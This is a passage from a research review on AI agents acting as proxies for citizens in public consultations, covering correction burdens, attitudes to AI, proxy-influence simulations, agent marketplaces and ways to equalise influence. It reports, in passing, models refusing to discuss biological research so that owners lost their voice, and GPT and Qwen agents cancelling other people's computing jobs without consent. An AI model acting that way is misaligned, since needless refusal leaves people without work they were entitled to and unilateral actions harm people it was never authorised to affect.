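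One user complained about a passage in expert prose, "I don't even know what this is saying", and the rewrite removed the jargon. Formal language helps a planning objection, but it can also stop the person being represented from noticing a mistake. A less confident user might have said nothing and assumed that the proxy knew best.

### Correction is also participation

Correcting a proxy takes the resources that Brady, Verba and Schlozman identified for political participation in general. Owners need time to read the opinion, the skill to see what is wrong and explain it, and usually a prompt to look, which the weekly email provides.

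Correcting a proxy's memory changes its future opinions but not its past ones, so an owner whose proxy repeated the same misunderstanding in 15 debates would have to find and fix each opinion separately. Low and colleagues conclude that this problem gets worse the more useful the platform is to someone. The platform also can't tell whether an owner is correcting an error or has changed their mind.

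Correction could therefore create unequal voice even if all proxies were equally accurate at first, as interviews could in the imaginary town. If every proxy there were right 70 percent of the time, and 30 percent of well-resourced owners but only 10 percent of poorer ones fixed every mistake, poorer residents would have a fifth less voice than well-resourced ones. If proxies are also less accurate for some groups at the start, as in the Brazilian study, correction could widen that gap.

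Low and colleagues did not measure whether correction varies with users' education or political interest, and eight people would be too few to tell. A study could test this by asking users about both when they sign up, then paying a random sample of owners to review their proxies' opinions and mark the errors. Without that review, researchers could not tell whether a group that rarely corrects its proxies is leaving errors in place or has more accurate proxies.

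The researchers could then see who fixes errors without being paid to look. If less educated owners miss more errors but catch up when the opinions are in plain language, skill is the main obstacle. If the gap closes when reminders are more frequent, the problem is attention. If people with little interest in politics ignore errors whatever their education, easier tools won't help much. The study would need about 350 people in each group, several times as many as Habermolt had, to reliably detect a difference between correction rates of 12 and 6 percent.

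### Who would sign up

Habermolt's users were probably unusual. The site deliberately looks like a meme site, with lobsters, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide directory entry *Habermolt*. The site's debates include subjects such as AI safety governance, so it is likely to attract people who already like AI.

More conventional civic tools have the same difficulty. Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, tested an AI tool that finds and summarises what residents said at council meetings in Ann Arbor and Seattle. After using it, 46 percent of participants felt their voice was heard in local government, up from 28 percent. But the study had only 72 participants, who were civically engaged and mostly regular chatbot users. People who avoid both politics and chatbots might react differently.

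Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 adults to find out how AI affects the wider public's willingness to take part, with quotas to match the German population by age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six out of 12 tasks in running an online public discussion, such as choosing a balanced group of participants, summarising arguments or checking facts. AI tools did the work in three of the six, chosen at random, and people did it in the other three. After each description, respondents rated on a seven-point scale how interested they would be in joining such a discussion.

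When people ran the task, 47.4 percent of respondents were interested, compared with 40.0 percent when AI did, a drop of about one-sixth. The share who expected a good-quality discussion fell from 56.9 to 47.5 percent. Respondents were especially wary of AI summarising and organising arguments, which many researchers consider its most promising use, but they rated AI and human fact-checkers about the same.

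The average penalty for AI was 0.30 points on the seven-point scale, but it varied with people's attitudes to AI. It was about 0.47 for someone one standard deviation more worried about AI than average, and about 0.13 for someone one standard deviation less worried. The penalty was also smaller for people who saw more benefits in AI, used it more, or thought it could have human qualities such as a sense of humour. It disappeared or reversed among people with favourable views on several of these questions.

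### A divide by attitude instead of education?

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide" that does not follow the familiar ones. Income and education did not significantly predict willingness to take part, whether AI or people ran the discussion.

This evidence against an education gap is weaker than it sounds. The published analysis tested whether the AI penalty varied with attitudes to technology and AI, but did not report whether it varied with education. It also held political interest and AI use constant, so if graduates are more interested in politics and use AI more, the estimate would leave out some of education's influence. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch say they do not know how attitudes to AI are distributed across society. If less educated people worry more about AI, a divide based on attitudes to AI would partly reproduce the existing divide by education.

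Survey respondents can express interest without giving up an evening, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suspect that money and time matter more once people have to act. Doherty and colleagues also asked only about interest, and they found that people with degrees in the Chicago area were more interested in participatory budgeting. The German result therefore shows that attitudes to AI matter, but education may still matter too.

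The experiment also concerned AI that runs a discussion, not AI that speaks for someone. The penalty could be larger for a proxy. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites a German study in which people considered AI less legitimate when it replaced human decision-makers than when it supported them. But a proxy, unlike an AI moderator, saves people the time of taking part themselves, so some busy people who dislike AI may still use one.

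### Will the divide last?

The survey dates from February 2025, and far more people have used AI since. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think attitudes could improve as people benefit from AI, worsen if it takes their jobs, or matter less as AI becomes ordinary.

The success of the Habermas Machine offers some hope, because its participants judged actual statements and liked them, while the Germans judged only a description. But the participants had already agreed to take part, so the study did not include people who would have refused. An authority that invites the public to an AI-run discussion has to persuade people before they have tried it.

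Using AI more doesn't seem to be enough to remove the penalty. In the German data, each extra point on the scale of AI use reduced the penalty by only 0.03, so removing the average penalty would take a rise of ten points, or six standard deviations. Familiarity might also change how risky or useful people think AI is, and those views had larger effects, but a survey taken at one moment can't show whether it does.

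The reasons people gave for refusing suggest that part of the divide will last. Among the 761 respondents who had little or no interest in at least one AI-run format, 45 percent mentioned distrust or fear of AI, which a good track record might reduce. Another 13 percent said they preferred dealing with people, and a better model might not change their minds.

Later evidence is mixed. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain, who were given descriptions of political campaigners that were either human or AI chatbots. People found the chatbots less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds, but they were not consistently less willing to talk to them. This may be because campaign outreach is different from public debate, or because few people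 want to talk to campaigners of any kind. Curiosity about AI in politics can also wear off. Gudiño-Rosero notes that support for an "AI mayor" in Tama City, a Tokyo suburb, fell in later elections.

The divide will probably shrink but not disappear. An authority could test this among its own residents by randomly inviting some to a discussion run by people, some to one run by AI, and others to send an AI proxy. If it recorded the education and attitude to AI of those who accepted and those who declined, it would learn whether the people who declined were the ones it already heard from least.

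## Google DeepMind's test of influence among AI proxies

Even if everyone had an accurate AI proxy, some proxies might influence a group's decision more than others. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, measured this in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They ran thousands of budget discussions among proxies for simulated people, then had 746 real people try a proxy for themselves.

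In the simulations, people got more of what they wanted if they told their proxies to write longer messages, compromise less and state exact numbers. Real people preferred having a proxy to leaving the decision to a single AI, but were happiest speaking for themselves. The study did not test whether richer or better educated people would give their proxies better instructions.

### Five proxies and one budget

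Anthis and colleagues first asked proxies to write rules for teams of AI agents, but the proxies agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. The researchers then had them divide a fixed budget among several priorities, so that more money for one meant less for the others. On AI and the economy, for example, the priorities were economic growth, laws protecting human jobs, higher taxes on AI companies, and a universal basic income (a regular payment to every citizen).

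Each simulated discussion had four steps:

1. A language model played five people from a set of 368 with invented life stories. The researchers based the set on the make-up of the US population.
2. An AI proxy interviewed each person about the topic.
3. The five proxies discussed the budget, sending one message each per round.
4. After each round, another AI, the Policy Writer, drafted or revised the budget.

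Each proxy also received instructions that appeared to come from its owner. These instructions set the length of its messages (5 to 100 words), how cooperative and how analytical it should be on scales from 1 to 10, and whether it should state its owner's preferred percentages. The researchers randomized the instructions, the speaking order and the underlying model, so the effects they found do not reflect differences between the kinds of people who give each instruction.

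The researchers started 6,000 discussions and dropped 53 because a model refused to discuss biological research, which left 5,947. Refusals were rare, but a proxy that won't discuss a topic leaves the person it represents with no voice on it.

### Measuring influence

The researchers compared the budget each person wanted before the discussion with the group's final budget:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the absolute differences

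Suppose someone wants to split the money 50/30/10/10 and the group decides on 40/30/20/10. The differences are 10, 0, 10 and 0, which add up to 20. Half of that is 10, so the similarity is 90.

A person can score high without having had any influence. If a group settles on 30/30/20/20, a person who wanted an even split scores 90 and a person who wanted 70/10/10/10 scores 60, even if neither of their proxies had any effect. A city that compared raw scores could therefore mistake unusual views for weak proxies.

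Anthis and colleagues dealt with this by also comparing each person's wishes with the budgets of other groups that had discussed the same topic without that person's proxy. They did this in a second run of 6,000 discussions, in which all the proxies used Google's Gemini models. Similarity averaged 75.0 for a person's own group and 68.8 for other groups, so having a proxy in the discussion raised similarity by about 6.2 points.

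### What raised influence

The table shows effects from the Gemini run. The figures for message length, cooperation and analytical style assume that the effect is the same at every point on the scale.

| Change to one proxy | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Cooperation score of 1 instead of 10 | 3.1 |
| Stating the owner's percentages instead of no numbers | 2.5 |
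| Demanding exaggerated percentages instead of no numbers | 2.1 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |
| Analytical score of 10 instead of 1 | about 0 |

These effects are large compared with the 6.2 points that the average proxy is worth to its owner. If they can be added together, a proxy that writes 100 words, concedes little and states percentages would be worth about 10 points, and a brief, agreeable proxy that gives no numbers about 1.5.

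The original run, with models from five companies, showed the same pattern, but the choice of model mattered more. Proxies using Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those using Mistral Large had the least. Stating true percentages worked better than exaggerating them, whereas in the Gemini run the two worked about equally well.

Analytical style made no difference in either run. Proxies that made simple appeals in everyday words did as well as proxies that built logical arguments with evidence. That is encouraging for less educated people, since formal prose did help with planning objections and financial complaints. But the Policy Writer was a single model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and an official or a different AI might give more weight to formal arguments.

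The advantage of speaking late may arise because the Policy Writer drafts its budget right after reading the last message. Chairs of human meetings may also favor late speakers, but in this format the effect is easy to measure and correct.

### Who would give the best instructions

Telling a proxy to state exact percentages is free, but owners have to know that it helps. Suppose that in the imaginary town, half of the well-resourced residents give this instruction and only a tenth of the poorer ones do. In the Gemini run, a proxy with true percentages was worth 7.1 points and one without numbers 4.7. Proxies would then average 5.9 points for well-resourced residents and 4.9 for poorer ones, giving the well-resourced a fifth more influence. As with unequal accuracy, the council could not see this in its participation figures.

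If everyone gave the best instructions, much of this advantage would disappear, because a budget cannot move towards everyone at once. But some people will probably learn to give them much earlier than others. *Agentic Interactions*, an economic study of people who delegate to AI agents, found large differences in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own goals. Gender and personality helped to predict how well people's agents did, even though the agents had no information about either. Few of Low and colleagues' users on Habermolt ever corrected their proxies, so many people may also leave the default instructions in place.

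Companies may have a reason to sell more forceful proxies. In the part of the DeepMind study with real people, participants whose proxies were less cooperative were keener to have a proxy speak for them. One participant with the opposite experience complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

Aggressive instructions do not always work, though. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on the AI company's models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale after adjusting for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a study of a large competition between negotiating agents, found that warm agents got better results than cold ones, largely by reaching more deals.

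The difference probably arises because a buyer who dislikes a pushy agent can refuse to trade, while the Policy Writer had to produce a budget whether or not the proxies agreed. Like the Policy Writer, public authorities have to decide even when the people they consult do not agree, so less cooperative proxies may do better in politics than in a market. Anthropic's experiment was also small enough to miss a modest effect.

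### Better models and paid agents

Project Deal gives clearer evidence that the quality of the model matters. In two of its four runs of the market, Anthropic randomly assigned each person an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, and the median price in the market was $12. In one case, the same broken bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

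The people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* similarly warns that people struggle to judge the quality of potential delegates. A citizen whose proxy lost an argument in a public consultation would find it even harder to judge, because there would be no price to show what a better proxy could have achieved.

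Personal agents are already on sale at different prices. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse in the United States, an agent that can fill in forms, handle email and negotiate for its user. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Later that month, OpenAI announced its own agents, called Dots, along with a new $500 monthly plan, according to *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Neither company markets its agent for politics, but an agent that can send email and fill in forms could also answer a public consultation.

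Prices are falling quickly. OpenAI first offered dots only to people who paid $100 a month, then added them to its $20 plan on 2 December 2026 after making its models more efficient, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. That is still $240 a year, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists only paid plans. Part of the saving comes from sending some tasks to cheaper models. If the system treated a letter to the council as routine, a weaker model might write it without the subscriber knowing.

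It is uncertain how much a better subscription would help in a public decision. In the DeepMind simulation, the gap between the most and least influential Gemini models was about half as large as the gain from stating percentages, which is free. This fits Sharp and colleagues' view that a cheap agent may be good enough for most purposes. But models from different companies differed more in influence, and in Project Deal the model mattered more than the instructions.

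People without an agent do not necessarily lose either. In the trading game in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people who never used their AI delegate during a game did better on average than those who did. The delegates tended to propose trades with larger combined gains, and their presence also improved the trades that people proposed unaided. A fixed public budget offers much less of this shared gain, because money for one priority has to come from another.

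### What 746 people thought

For the second part of the study, Anthis and colleagues recruited Americans from Prolific, an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person went through three processes in random order, on a different topic each time:

- In the direct discussion, they took part themselves, alongside four AI agents playing other people.
- In the proxy process, an AI interviewed them and then spoke for them.
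- In the single-AI process, the Policy Writer interviewed them, received four mock interviews with other people, and wrote the budget on its own.

On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for speaking directly, 6.9 for the proxy and 6.1 for the single AI. The proxy therefore closed 53 percent of the gap between the single AI and speaking directly (0.8 out of 1.5 points). The researchers' main figure, 68 percent, is higher because it comes from a longer satisfaction questionnaire. In ratings people gave during a process, the proxy closed only about 40 percent of the gap. On questions about whether the process was fair, it closed 82 percent, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of direct discussion.

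Participants generally agreed that their proxies had represented them well, and their ratings of the proxies' accuracy explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves. Some missed being able to act during the discussion. Others found direct discussion harder, and one had trouble "keeping up with the AI bots". Slow readers and people who have difficulty typing might also find it harder, and a proxy could suit them better.

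People also changed their own views slightly more when they spoke for themselves. Their preferred budgets moved by 15.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 when a proxy spoke for them. Some of this movement may be people answering the same question differently the second time, but the difference between the processes supports the concern that people learn less when they delegate. The difference may be small because participants in the proxy process were still following the topic.

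People who already used AI more or viewed it more positively were more satisfied with all three processes. This matches the German finding that willingness to join an AI-run discussion depends on attitudes to AI. If regular AI users are more comfortable with proxies, they will probably take them up first. Gender and race did not significantly predict which process people preferred. The researchers asked about income and education but do not discuss either separately.

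These ratings measure how people felt, and Project Deal shows that people can be content with an agent that gets them a worse result. The sample included only people who had signed up for online studies, and those who avoid such studies may also be wary of AI. The "direct" discussion was with machines, and participants split evenly when asked to choose between a proxy and a discussion with other humans. The budgets had no real consequences, and the topics were all about AI.

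### One agent each, or one for everyone

The DeepMind participants rated a single AI lowest, but it has an advantage for equality because nobody can buy a better one. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a team of agents, one per person, with a single coordinator serving everyone. They ran five models through 77 scenarios in which several people had to share something limited, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order.

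The teams did worse on average than the coordinator in all four types of task. On the computing budget, teams that used Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent. Everyone still had a representative as teams grew from four agents to sixteen, but the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

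The group orders and bookings most closely resemble unequal voice. In each one, a single user had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had received the request 94 to 99 percent of the time, but had read the message before ordering only 47 to 67 percent of the time. A resident would have the same problem if their proxy filed a comment that the decision-maker never read.

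How agents treated one another also depended on the model. With the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without their consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. An owner might benefit from this behaviour without asking for it, or lose out by choosing a model that doesn't do this.

The comparison with politics has limits. The researchers could score most of these tasks because they knew which jobs or patients were most urgent, but citizens often disagree about what is most urgent. A single coordinator would also give its operator great power. An authority that chose the model and wrote its instructions could bias every decision at once, and residents would have no agent of their own to object.

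### Ways to equalise proxies

Changing the rules of discussion could remove several of the advantages in the DeepMind simulation. The proxies were told not to ask owners for percentages in follow-up questions, so owners who volunteered them gained influence. A public platform could ask everyone to divide the budget and pass all the answers to the Policy Writer. It could also limit message length, and rotate the speaking order or have all the proxies write at once. These changes follow from the results, but Anthis and colleagues did not test whether they equalise influence.

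The researchers suggest speaking budgets, such as letting each agent speak up to ten times at moments it chooses, but say the effects have yet to be tested. Equal budgets would stop a talkative proxy from dominating, but a stronger model might choose its moments better and so keep some of its advantage.

It would be harder to equalise how cooperative proxies are. A city could make them all equally cooperative, but people reasonably differ in how much they care about an issue. A tenant facing eviction may want a proxy that refuses to compromise, while a neighbour with a mild preference may not mind giving way. If their proxies are equally cooperative, the decision will reflect less of that difference.

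An authority could also provide one public model for everyone, which would remove the advantage of paying for a better one. The Gemini run suggests that this would not be enough, because message length, cooperation and stated numbers still affected influence when all the proxies came from the same family of models. A shared model would also spread any bias it had to every proxy, as happened in the simulated votes in Aarau and Zurich. None of these studies tested whether a public model narrows the gap between richer and poorer people, but a city could test this by randomly giving some residents the public proxy and letting others bring their own.

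*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes two proposals for markets, a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but suggests that an easy solution is unlikely. Matching agents by ability makes some sense for selling a bike, but it would not work for a public budget because everyone affected by the decision has to be part of the same process. Splitting residents into groups with strong and weak proxies would only postpone the contest until the groups' proposals were considered together.

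Some fixes from *Worse Together* worked in its own tasks. The researchers reran failed group orders with a check that stopped an agent from ordering until it had read all its messages. With Opus 5, 73 percent of these reruns met the request, compared with 46 percent without the check. In the clinic task, clearer instructions to every agent raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84 percent. A council could adapt the check by requiring the Policy Writer to answer each proxy's main point before finalising a budget, although Paliskara and colleagues did not test anything like a public consultation.

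An authority can also rerun a discussion among proxies, which it cannot do with a human meeting. It could remove one person's proxy, repeat the discussion several times and measure how far the budget moves. Averaging the results by income and education would show which groups' proxies had influence. The authority would need residents' consent to use their details, and computing time for many reruns. The agents in *Worse Together* processed about 3.4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, in a single pass through 74 scenarios, although a five-proxy discussion of a few rounds would need far fewer.
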